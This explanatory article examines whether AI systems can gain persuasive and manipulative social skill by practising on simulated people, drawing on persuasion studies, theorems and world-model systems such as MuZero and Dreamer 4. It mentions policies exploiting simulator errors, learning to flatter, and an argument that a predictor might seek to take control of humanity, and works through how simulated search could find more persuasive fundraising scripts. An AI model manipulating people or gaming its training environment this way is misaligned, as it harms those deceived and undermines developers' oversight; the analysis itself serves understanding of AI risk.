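# The circularity objection to learning social skill from simulated people

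## What is the circularity objection?

The circularity objection is an argument about how fast artificial intelligence can acquire social skill, meaning the ability to get people and institutions to respond as one wants. AI systems have mastered games such as chess and Go by playing huge numbers of simulated games. According to the objection, they cannot learn social skill this way, because building a simulated person good enough to practise on already requires the social understanding that the practice is meant to provide. People who accept the argument usually expect the ability of AI systems to manipulate people, or to find their way through a company or a ministry, to grow slowly and mostly through contact with the real world.

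"Social skill" is a broad term here. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a loose family of abilities, including mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception, for changing what people believe, want, feel or attend to so that they do what the influencer wants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The objection applies to both, though probably not equally, because a deception has to fit what a particular listener already believes and is likely to check, while a sound argument can work on many listeners for the same reason.

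### Practice, policies and simulators

A policy is a rule for choosing actions to reach a goal. A fundraiser's policy, for example, determines what to say next given what the donor has said so far. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In the usual notation, the policy π picks an action *a* in a situation *s*, and a new situation *s′* follows with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The aim is a policy with a high expected total score, J(π, P).

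A simulator (also called a world model or forward model) predicts how a person or institution responds to an action. It is an estimate of P, written P̂. A system that trains against P̂ looks for a policy π with a high J(π, P̂), and its builders hope that J(π, P) is also high. The difference between these two values is the sim-to-real gap.

Simulators matter because reinforcement learning usually takes very many trials. A system that starts from nothing tends to have low sample efficiency, meaning that it improves little per trial.

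Go is about the easiest case for learning by simulation. The rules fix which position follows each move and who has won at the end, so a short program that applies them is a perfect simulator: P̂ equals P, and a trial takes almost no computation. The system can also play against a copy of itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go this way, and it learned chess in about nine hours, as a reader recalled in a comment on Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI. Playing a copy works because a move that survives the best possible reply is good against any opponent. Persuasion offers no such guarantee, because a system that practises on copies of itself learns what persuades those copies, which may not persuade people.

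Real people make poor practice partners by comparison. A million ten-minute conversations would take 19 years in sequence. Holding a thousand at once cuts that to a week, so the cost of recruiting people limits short conversations more than time does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, needed 6,923 people to get 18,978 conversations across four experiments. When an outcome takes a year, such as whether a colleague stays loyal or an agency grants a permit, running trials in parallel gives more of them, but each still takes a year.

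People also can't be reset. A Go program can go back to move 40 and try something else, but a fundraiser can't undo a pitch that a donor has already heard. People also notice when someone is probing them. In the same thread at Understanding AI, a reply apparently by Lee says that if a stranger starts asking many employees oddly specific questions, the firm will probably work out what is going on and tell its staff to stop talking.

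### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the objection comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A high level of social skill requires practice, that is, many attempts with a score for each.
2. Practice on that scale requires a simulator, because real people are too slow, too costly and too likely to notice.
3. A simulator faithful enough to teach the skill requires social understanding equal to the skill.
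4. So simulation cannot be where the skill first comes from.

The usual support for premise 1 is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. A post on the blog Wyclif's Dust lists negotiation, sales and management among the skills that depend on it. Text does convey some tacit knowledge, since someone who reads an internet forum for long enough picks up a feel for its culture. But much of it is probably never written down, and it may not transfer from one place to another either. The post's example is a town planner, whose knowledge of Leeds might not help in Bristol. If reading were enough to learn these skills, practice would be unnecessary and the objection would not arise.

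Premise 2 is plausible for a developer who wants to train a system quickly and privately. It is weaker for a company willing to let its product learn from its customers, which is slower and more public but involves no simulation.

The objection depends mostly on premise 3, which Go shows can't be true of simulators in general. A programmer who plays Go badly can write down its rules, and a system can still become the best player in the world by practising on the result. A defender of the objection therefore has to say what is different about people. The obvious answer is that nobody has the rules for how people behave. A person's responses depend on beliefs, habits and loyalties that no one has written out, so the builder has to discover them, which looks a lot like understanding people. But premise 3 also relies on the assumption, made without argument, that understanding people in this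 sense is the same as being able to influence them.

There is a second gap between premise 3 and the conclusion, because whoever builds the simulator need not be the one who learns from it. Experienced negotiators might put what they know into a simulator, and an AI system might then learn negotiation from it. The AI would have learned the skill from simulation, even though the skill did not originate there. So the objection is strongest for skill beyond that of the best humans, where no expert has the understanding the builder would need.

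### Who has made it

Lee comes close to the argument in an essay on the limits of simulation. Its thesis, as quoted approvingly by a reader at Understanding AI, is that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation." The claim covers simulation of any kind, and Lee's usual example is a rocket. In the comments on an earlier essay, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, someone who seems to be Lee explains that nobody can simulate a launch atom by atom. Engineers have to simplify, and they can only find out whether they simplified correctly by launching a real rocket and comparing. Another reply there, about training language models on text written by other models, makes the general claim that only interaction with the outside world produces new knowledge.

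One reader of the essay on simulation raises the circularity problem, suggesting that the only way to get a good world simulator for training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth) is to have another AGI gather the data and build it. The reader then partly retreats, proposing that one language model could act as "game master" for another, as in a role-playing game, with the player limited by how accurately the game master models the world. A second reader asks whether an AI with imperfect information could ever teach another to do better than itself. The reply is that it couldn't pass on better knowledge but might still let the other system practise acting and thinking through consequences. This concession matters because premise 1 requires practice in acting.

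In forum discussions of AI risk, some writers make a shorter form of the argument that is specific to social skill. They argue that an AI with more charisma than any human would have to understand our social feelings better than we do, and that being a computer gives it no advantage in this. Others argue instead that nobody can easily measure how persuasive a given reply was, so training has no score to optimize.

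In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives the fullest recent argument related to the objection, and it is broader than any of these. Reed argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most skills. According to Reed, simulation cannot supply that data, partly because a lab cannot score tasks it doesn't yet understand and partly because markets produce the relevant data only by running. Reed concludes that superintelligence outside coding will have to wait for deployment across the economy.

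### The forecast of slow progress

If the argument is sound, an AI system gains social skill only as fast as it gains experience with real people, so it could not become a master manipulator overnight inside a data centre. That experience takes time, costs money and leaves witnesses. Bits and Bobs' *The long pole of runaway AI* (2025) gives a general version of this argument. It predicts that computers will quickly get radically better at fields they can simulate well, as they did with code for web interfaces, which a program can run and then inspect on screen, but that fields made up of complex interactions will stay fairly hard.

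Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the opposite. In an October 2023 post quoted in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), he predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. For conversations between strangers, the evidence supports him. Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose the issue and researched it beforehand. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. These results count against a view Lee apparently took in the earlier thread, that an AI would be at a huge disadvantage because it has no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face.

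This result is less clearly a problem for the circularity objection. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to how much information they could deploy quickly. Coached human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A system can get this advantage from reading widely and writing fast, with little or no practice on people, so premise 1 fails for this kind of persuasion and premise 3 doesn't apply. Tadepalli also finds no evidence that the laboratory results have carried over to persuasion outside the laboratory. The forecast of slowness could still be right for the parts of social skill that a single conversation doesn't test, such as building trust over months, keeping up a deception that others are checking, or getting an institution to act.

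### Three versions

People who raise the objection tend to run three different claims together, and evidence that sinks one can leave the others afloat.

The data version of the objection is that building the simulator takes the same real-world data that simulation was meant to make unnecessary. Lee's thesis is an example of this version. There is some support for it from industry. Simile, a company that builds simulations of people, writes that today's language models miss the nuances of human behaviour and that the field needs new ways of collecting data. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which "digital twins", models of particular individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

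But a simulator that needs real data can still reduce the total amount needed. Suppose that building and checking the simulator takes *n* new observations of real people, and that learning the skill directly would take *N* real trials. The data version is true only if *n* is at least as large as *N*. One of Lee's critics in the earlier thread made much the same argument. Records of past tests are data too, more data means fewer new tests, and a dangerous AI could run some tests as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of the humans. A developer can also reuse one simulator for many policies, which lowers the number of new observations needed per policy. A simulator would refute the data version if it were built from existing records, or from a modest number of new ones, and brought a policy to a level that would otherwise take far more real trials. The main reply to the objection, that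 language models pretrained on human text already simulate people, is a bet that such a simulator exists. *the eon of simulation* offers a cautious form of this reply, in which text gives a model a faithful but partial proxy of human thought.

The coverage version is that the simulator will be wrong about moves nobody has tried, which are the moves a better policy needs. A builder fits P̂ to records of how people responded to what others did, so P̂ can be accurate where there are many records. A policy that outperforms everyone in the records has to do something different from them at some point, and there the records no longer keep P̂ accurate. Training may even push the policy toward such moves, because an error in the policy's favour raises its score just as a real improvement would. This is called simulator exploitation.

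Even a small departure from the situations in the records can change how people behave. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, with fewer "buts" and fewer reasons for their own side, apparently because they thought an AI could not be persuaded. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more. A simulator that had learned only from humans talking to humans would predict too much arguing with an AI, so its simulated people would be more stubborn than real ones. In other situations, the error could just as easily make them more gullible, and a policy trained on them would then do worse than expected with real people.

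New moves are sometimes within reach, though. Another objection to Lee was that engineers get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without building trial versions, because their models capture mechanics that also hold for buildings nobody has built. The coverage version would be false for people if some simulator had captured human responses in a similarly general way. Evidence of this would be a policy finding an approach absent from the records, the simulator predicting how people will respond to it, and real people then responding that way.

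The skill version of the objection is that building the simulator takes the same competence as the target skill. The reader who wanted an AGI to build the simulator had this version in mind, and the forum remark about charisma is close to it. Large amounts of data would not answer it, because the alleged shortage is of understanding. A test would measure how well a model influences real people, use that model as the simulator, train a policy inside it without any outside trials, and then measure the policy on real people. If the policy clearly outperformed the model, that would refute the skill version, because the policy would have learned something the model could not do. A sign that is easier to look for would be humans or models that predict other people well but remain bad at influencing them.

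## Is predicting people the same skill as influencing them?

The skill version of the objection is that building a simulator of people takes the same skill as influencing them. This is partly a logical claim, and we can check that part by writing down what a simulator and a policy each have to do.

In a conversation, the simulator supplies P(response | history, action), where the history is everything said so far, and the policy picks an action given the same history. The best policy for a given goal picks the action with the highest expected success under P, counting everything that may follow. P and the goal together determine which policy is best, but someone still has to find it, just as someone still has to find the best opening move in chess even though the rules determine it.

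The term "world model" tends to blur this difference. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to many kinds of model, including ones that jointly predict observations and actions. A language model trained on fundraising transcripts is one example. It is a simulator because it predicts the donor's lines, and a policy because it also predicts the fundraiser's lines, P(action | history). But that policy imitates the fundraisers in the transcripts and may be far from the best policy under P.

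A simulator used to choose actions must do more than predict what usually happens. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a model must evaluate every action under consideration, including those the agent will never take. If fundraisers mostly ask for large gifts when a donor already seems keen, large requests will look more effective in the records than they would be with a donor picked at random. A model could predict those records perfectly and still be a poor basis for deciding how much to ask for. But what the model lacks is causal knowledge of how donors respond, which is still knowledge about donors rather than skill at choosing words.

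### Forward and inverse models

Researchers who study movement have made the same distinction for decades. In a 1992 paper, Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart distinguished a forward model, which predicts the outcome of an action, from an inverse model, which finds an action that produces a desired outcome. For an arm, the forward model predicts the position of the hand from the muscle commands. Reaching for a cup requires an inverse model to find muscle commands that bring the hand to the cup.

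The inverse is hard to learn directly, because many different commands put the hand in the same place and the average of two good commands can be a bad one. Jordan and Rumelhart's learner therefore acquires the forward model first, from whatever commands it happens to try, so it doesn't have to be good at reaching to learn where its hand goes. It then trains the controller by using the forward model to work out how changing a command would change the outcome, and so which way to correct it.

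A simulated donor is a forward model in this sense, and a fundraiser's policy is an inverse model, which goes from the desired gift to the words that will get it. According to the skill version of the objection, nobody can have a forward model of people without also having an inverse model. People are much harder to model than arms, but that alone is no reason to think the forward model depends on the inverse model.

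### A search through 8,000 scripts

Suppose a fundraiser sends three messages and has 20 options for each, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible scripts. The fundraisers in the records use only 50 of them, and 20% of their conversations end in a gift. Suppose also that one of the other 7,950 scripts would succeed 60% of the time.

A model that imitates these fundraisers uses the same 50 scripts about as often as they do, so it also succeeds about 20% of the time. Filtering the records helps a little. Suppose half of the 50 scripts succeed 10% of the time and half 30%, and the fundraisers use them all equally. A model trained only on the successful conversations would use the better half three times as often as the worse half, and it would succeed 25% of the time. If it used only the better half, it would succeed 30% of the time. Reweighting the records can't raise the rate above 30%,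 because the script that succeeds 60% of the time isn't in them.

Suppose a developer uses the same model as a simulator. For each of the 8,000 scripts, the developer runs 400 simulated conversations and counts the gifts. For a script that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. For a 20% script it is 2 points, so even the best result among several thousand such scripts will almost certainly be below 30%, and the 60% script will be easy to identify. The search takes 3.2 million simulated conversations, about 170 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected from real people, but no outside trials.

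The same model gave the 20% result when used to predict fundraisers and the 60% result when used to predict donors. Before the search, neither the fundraisers nor the developer could have named the best script, and the model would not have produced it if asked to continue a transcript. So a system can have the simulator without having the skill, which refutes the skill version as a claim of logic.

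The example assumes that the model is right about scripts nobody has tried, which is possible. The 50 scripts contain 150 messages drawn from 60 options, so each option could appear in the records two or three times. Suppose the best option in each position multiplies the odds of a gift by about 1.8 compared with a typical option, whatever the other messages are. Adding the three best options one by one raises the success rate from 20% to 31%, 45% and then 60%. A model that had learned their separate effects would correctly predict the result of combining them without having seen that combination. If the messages interact, so that a joke in the first one spoils a serious appeal in the third, the model could be badly wrong. The coverage version of the objection predicts this sort of error, but the skill version requires a problem even when the simulator is accurate, and there isn't one in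 this example.

### A theorem that runs the other way

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals has a simulator of its environment encoded in its policy. This might seem to help the objector, who could argue that if skill and simulator come together, nobody can get the simulator first.

The theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent. The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change over time, the agent sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent follows a fixed rule without randomising. It can pursue goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals that offer a choice of sequences. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent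 could have. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 20% and δ is 10%, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 20 percentage points of the truth for goals of depth 10, which is nearly worthless. At depth 100, it guarantees one within 6 points. The theorem is therefore about agents that can carry out long plans reliably.

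The proof recovers the simulator from the agent's choices between options that work like bets. In a fundraising version, the agent must ask for a monthly gift 100 times. Its first action commits it to getting either more than *r* acceptances or at most *r*, and it succeeds if it gets the result it chose. When *r* is small, a capable agent chooses "more than *r*". As *r* rises, the agent switches to "at most *r*" around the median number of acceptances. If it switches at 20, the chance that a request succeeds is about 20%. Repeating the procedure for every situation and action recovers the whole simulator, without the agent ever reporting a probability. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals,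 as long as they did well on average.

None of this establishes premise 3. The theorem shows that a competent agent has a model, but premise 3 requires the converse, that any agent with the model is already competent. An agent with a model still has to plan, using the model and a goal to compute a policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that an agent may not use the model it encodes, and they allow for agents that know their environment well but plan badly. Such agents could not exist if the skill version were true. They also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. If it is harder, an agent could learn the model before becoming competent.

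It's also doubtful how far the theorem applies to people. A donor who has heard a pitch can't go back to not having heard it, so some states can't be reached again. Much of what matters about donors is also hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments that are only partly observed. With randomising agents, the failure rate δ must be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate. The extension still assumes that every state can be reached again.

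Short exchanges may not require a model. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next outcome even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. A canvasser with time for one sentence needs to know which sentence works best, but not whether it works on 20% of people or 60%.

### Persuading with and without a model of the listener

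Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested how separate the skills of predicting and influencing people are in practice. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In the study's game, a persuader chooses which facts to disclose to a listener, aiming to get the listener to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener starts without four of the nine relevant facts. Learning all four would lead the listener to a proposal the persuader doesn't want, but learning only a particular two would lead to the persuader's favourite.

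In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. Some persuaders could see the bot's values and knowledge, and others had to ask about them. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65% of games when it could see this information and 6% when it had to ask, which is no better than disclosing facts at random. Human persuaders won 22% when they could see it and 29% when they had to ask.

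For the skill version, the human score of 22% is the most interesting, because these people had nearly everything that determined the bot's choice in front of them and still lost almost four games in five. There are 16 ways to disclose some, all or none of four facts. A short program with the bot's decision rule could try all 16 on a copy of the bot and win every time. The human persuaders didn't know the rule, or even whether they were talking to a bot, so some of their losses may come from a mistaken idea of the listener. But the game does show that a searcher with an accurate simulator needs little social skill, and the researchers didn't have to be good persuaders to write the bot's rule.

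The model o3 showed the opposite pattern, persuading people well but doing badly at working out a simple bot. When it couldn't see the bot's values, it asked fewer questions than the humans did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), so it often started talking before finding out what the bot cared about. In two further experiments with human listeners, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically clear only when the persuaders could see the listener's values and knowledge. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed through rhetoric, without explicit reasoning about the listener's mind. They add that o3's failures with the bot could have other causes, such as weak multi-step planning or the fact that the bot never volunteered information. Newer models may well do better at asking questions.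 Even so, o3's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting people and influencing them are the same skill.

### Is practice either useless or redundant?

The objector can give up the claim that the skills are identical and argue from a dilemma instead. If the simulator doesn't contain the knowledge of what would persuade people, practising inside it can't teach that knowledge. If it does, the system that has the simulator already has the knowledge, so practice is redundant.

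The same puzzle comes up for human thought. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, asks how people can learn anything from processes that take in no new observations. For example, if the left gear in a row of three interlocking gears turns clockwise, most people find out which way the right one turns by picturing it. Lombrozo's answer is that thinking makes knowledge already in the mind newly accessible. Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, and still drive there because they never put the two together.

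This answers the second half of the dilemma, which assumes there is only one way to have knowledge. A system can store enough information to determine an answer and still be unable to produce it when it has to act. For example, the 60% script follows from the donor simulator, but finding it takes 3.2 million runs.

Language models show the same gap on a smaller scale. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on questions about characters in short stories. On one set of two-option questions, Llama-3.1-8B identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the prompt included a reminder of the mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. The model could report what a character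 believed but mostly failed to use it when predicting behaviour. Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge to begin with.

Larger models once had a similar problem. In *SimpleToM* (2024), which introduced those questions, GPT-4o and other leading models of the time identified mental states more than 95% of the time but judged the characters' behaviour correctly in only 10% to 24.9% of cases. The results support the distinction between containing knowledge and applying it, but they also reveal a problem for simulation. A model that can identify a donor's beliefs but doesn't use them to predict the donor's reply is a poor simulator, and a policy trained with it would learn from the wrong replies.

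The redundancy claim also has a more technical form. In Shannon's information theory, a deterministic computation can't add information to its input. The simulator and the goal determine the best script, so finding it adds no information in Shannon's sense. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure suits an observer with unlimited computing power but misdescribes real learners. Their example is AlphaZero, whose only input was the rules of the game. By the standard measures it learned next to nothing, yet it ended up with a large network that could play at a superhuman level. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it. The redundancy half of the dilemma would hold for a being with unlimited computing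 power, for whom knowing the rules of Go and playing it perfectly would amount to the same thing, but no AI system has unlimited computing power.

Practice can still be redundant or useless. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to models that train on data they generate themselves. Such data helps only if it is neither too simple nor too hard for the model. A policy that already uses the 60% script gains nothing from more practice on the same donors. Practice also doesn't help a beginner whose attempts all fail, because no attempt scores better than another. The training algorithm has to keep practice between these extremes.

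The half of the dilemma that says practice in a simulator is useless is partly right. If a simulator doesn't reflect the fact that donors resent flattery, a policy can't learn this by practicing in it and may well learn to flatter. But a simulator can predict the parts of a conversation even when its training data don't include the whole. Lombrozo describes research on why language models do better when they reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helps when the training data contain clusters of related facts, because the model can link facts that never appeared together by going through the ones in between. Simulating a conversation one message at a time can work in a similar way. The training data may never have included a certain opening that led to a certain objection and then to a gift, but may have included each step often enough for the simulator to predict it.

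### Skilled persuaders in the training data

The objector's best rejoinder is that some of the text language models learn to predict was written by excellent negotiators, salespeople and con artists. To predict an excellent negotiator's next line, a model has to work out what such a negotiator would say, and it can then negotiate by saying it. On this view, a good simulator of people in general already has the skill of influencing them. The distinction between model and policy would still be correct in principle, but it would hardly apply to language models, the only simulators anyone seriously proposes to use.

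An older argument about prediction lends this some support. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and think about, and that these decisions must serve the goal of accuracy. Yudkowsky inferred that the goal-directed part of a predictor would try to take control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter reject this inference because, in the simplest model such a part could form of its own actions, those actions affect only the computation it belongs to. The objector needs only the earlier steps of Yudkowsky's argument, which this rebuttal does not address.

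Work by Finzi and colleagues also supports the rejoinder. A learner with limited computing power can find more structure in data than the process that produced the data used. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A learner without the computing power to apply the rules cell by cell does better to learn what kinds of moving object appear on the grid and how they behave. Similarly, a model that can't reproduce what goes on in a negotiator's brain might learn general principles of negotiation that the negotiator followed only by feel.

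The rejoinder probably succeeds for skill up to the level of the people in the data. A model that predicts good persuaders accurately should be able to persuade about as well as they do, without any search. The rejoinder is much weaker beyond that level, because an accurate predictor also has to reproduce people's limits. Cohen and Hutter rely on this when they argue that an imitator would be imitating people very poorly if it took control of humanity, since no human has ever done so. By the same reasoning, a model trained to imitate the fundraisers would be predicting them badly if it used the 60% script. Any principles of persuasion it had learned might shorten the search for that script, but the search would still be necessary.

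A developer could also train the simulator only on listeners' replies. It would still need some understanding of persuasion, because a wary donor's reply depends on what they think the fundraiser is trying to do, and predicting that reply means recognising the tactic. However, recognising a tactic is easier than devising one. Most people can tell when a salesperson is pressuring them but couldn't do the salesperson's job.

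The rejoinder is also a problem for anyone who uses the objection to forecast slow progress. If learning to predict text is enough to give a model the skill of the best persuaders it has read, the model has that skill when pretraining ends, before it has practised on anyone, real or simulated. The objection would still be right that the skill didn't come from simulation, but the model would have acquired it without the years of contact with real people that the forecast depends on.

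## How can practice inside a model create new skill?

A developer can find the best of 8,000 fundraising scripts by trying all of them on simulated donors, but longer conversations have too many possible scripts to try. Ten messages with 20 options each make about 10 trillion scripts, and a good fundraiser also adapts each message to the donor's last reply. Systems that learn from a simulator therefore improve a policy a little at a time. This is called model-based reinforcement learning, and its simplest form has four steps.

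1. Fit a simulator P̂ to records of situations, actions and what followed, along with a model of the score.
2. Start from a situation in the records. Let the policy choose an action and the simulator supply the response, and carry on until the imagined episode ends.
3. Score the episode.
4. Change the policy so that it chooses the actions from high-scoring episodes more often, then go back to step 2.

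Some systems also return to step 1 from time to time and use the improved policy to collect new real experience, while others never do. Both count as practice in simulation, but only a system that never returns shows what can be learned from a fixed set of records.

Practice inside a model is attractive because it takes fewer resources than practice in the real world. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that AI agents became superhuman at games, mathematics and coding because trials there take few resources, and that learned simulators could bring similar progress to fields where each trial takes many.

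### MuZero's search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans without being given the rules of the game. One neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third uses the hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and who will win. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, so a MuZero-style simulator of donors might predict whether they give without predicting what they say.

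Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 short simulations. Each simulation follows moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The networks evaluate that position, and MuZero uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. It then tends to play the move that the search visited most often. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value estimate to match the real outcome, so the next search starts from better guesses.

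MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go, although AlphaZero's search used the true rules. MuZero's Go play also kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, even though it had trained with about a tenth of a second per move. In Atari video games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

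### Could AlphaGo have learned from people alone?

The writer Gwern Branwen cited MuZero in a forum reply to a claim much like premise 2 of the objection. The claim was that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, would never have become superhuman if it could have practised only against people. Branwen answered that around 30 million people can play Go, that a game takes about two hours, and that AlphaGo's reinforcement learning used on the order of 30 million games. If every player had played AlphaGo once, it could have collected that many games in less than a day.

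Branwen also argued that MuZero could become superhuman with far fewer real games, starting from hundreds or thousands and then playing itself inside its learned model. Even if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, Branwen added, people could still play enough games in a day.

The MuZero paper doesn't support the low estimate. MuZero played all its training games under the true rules and used the learned model only to search for moves. The rules determined the position after each move, the winner, and which moves were legal at the start of each search. Deeper in the search, legal moves weren't listed, but the network soon learned not to predict illegal ones because it never saw any. The training program kept the most recent 1 million games in memory, which implies that MuZero played at least that many. Schrittwieser and colleagues report no run in which MuZero learned Go from a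 few thousand games and then practised entirely in its own model.

A million games is still within Branwen's margin of error, and about 3% of the world's Go players could play that many in an afternoon. So Branwen is probably right about Go, but mainly because real games are plentiful and quick. This reason doesn't apply to skills such as building trust, where one trial can take months.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model struggles to evaluate policies it has not seen, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly gets around this because its search favours moves the current policy already rates highly, where the model is more accurate. New real games also update the model as the policy changes, and a system that never returns to the real game does not get this correction.

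### Diamonds from recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one such system, Dreamer 4, which was trained to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. A player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig for the diamond, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

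MuZero searches before each move, whereas Dreamer's policy practises beforehand and then acts without searching. Dreamer 4's simulator also predicts what will appear on the screen, so a person can play inside it. When Hafner and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, the player could complete 14.

The training data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with video and a log of their actions. The simulator first learned to predict the video. The same network then learned to imitate the players at 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace, and to predict when a task had succeeded. In the last phase, the policy practised in simulated episodes that began from recorded moments. Reinforcement learning favoured actions with better results than expected and penalised straying too far from the imitation policy.

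Hafner and colleagues then tested the policies in 1,000 real games of an hour each. The table gives the percentage of games in which each policy obtained the item.

| Item | Imitation only | Imitation after learning to predict the game | With imagined practice added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

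The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice. It added almost nothing to the success rate for the stone pickaxe, though it cut the average time from 8.9 minutes to 6.7. For the iron pickaxe, it added 12 percentage points to the success rate. This is good evidence that practice in a learned model can improve a policy without new experience. But learning to predict the game had already added 16 points, so a defender of the skill version can fairly argue that prediction and skill overlap considerably, even if they aren't the same.

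The diamond result is modest. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only seven of 1,000 games, and it followed a fixed list of tasks that Hafner and colleagues wrote (10 logs, 20 planks, a crafting table and so on), so it did not work out the overall plan itself. The recordings apparently include people mining diamonds, since the success labels for that task come from the recordings. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, and the simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. A simulated negotiator with so short a memory would forget an offer made a minute earlier.

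Dreamer 4 didn't need less real experience than its predecessor. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds by practising in the game itself for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, though with simpler controls. Dreamer 4 instead learned from recordings of other players, which OpenAI had collected for an earlier project. This matters for the forecast of slow progress, because existing records take no time to gather. With logs of the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the simulator predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with logs for all of them, judging by how closely its images matched the real video.

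### Language models as practice environments

Since 2025, developers have trained software agents in a similar way, using a language model in place of the website or program the agent is learning to use. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DreamGym. When the agent clicks on a product in a simulated shop, a fairly small language model reasons about what would happen and writes a simplified version of the next page. The agent scores 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. The model also generates new tasks, mostly variations on ones the agent completes about half the time, so that practice is neither too easy nor too hard.

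On the shopping test WebShop, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.9% of the time after practising only in DreamGym, and 65.0% after 80,000 steps in the real test environment. When Chen and colleagues followed the simulated practice with 5,000 real steps, it reached 75.0%. On WebArena, a harder test with realistic websites, agents trained in DreamGym succeeded 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for agents trained on the sites themselves. (The paper's text claims more than 30%, but its table of results doesn't.)

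Chen and colleagues list DreamGym as using zero real data, but that figure excludes the recorded steps they used to train the simulator. In a separate test, an agent trained in a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps scored above 50% on WebShop. That is an eighth of the 80,000 real steps used in direct practice, though the resulting agent was somewhat worse. So the data version of the objection is right that the simulator needed real data, but wrong that it needed as much as direct practice.

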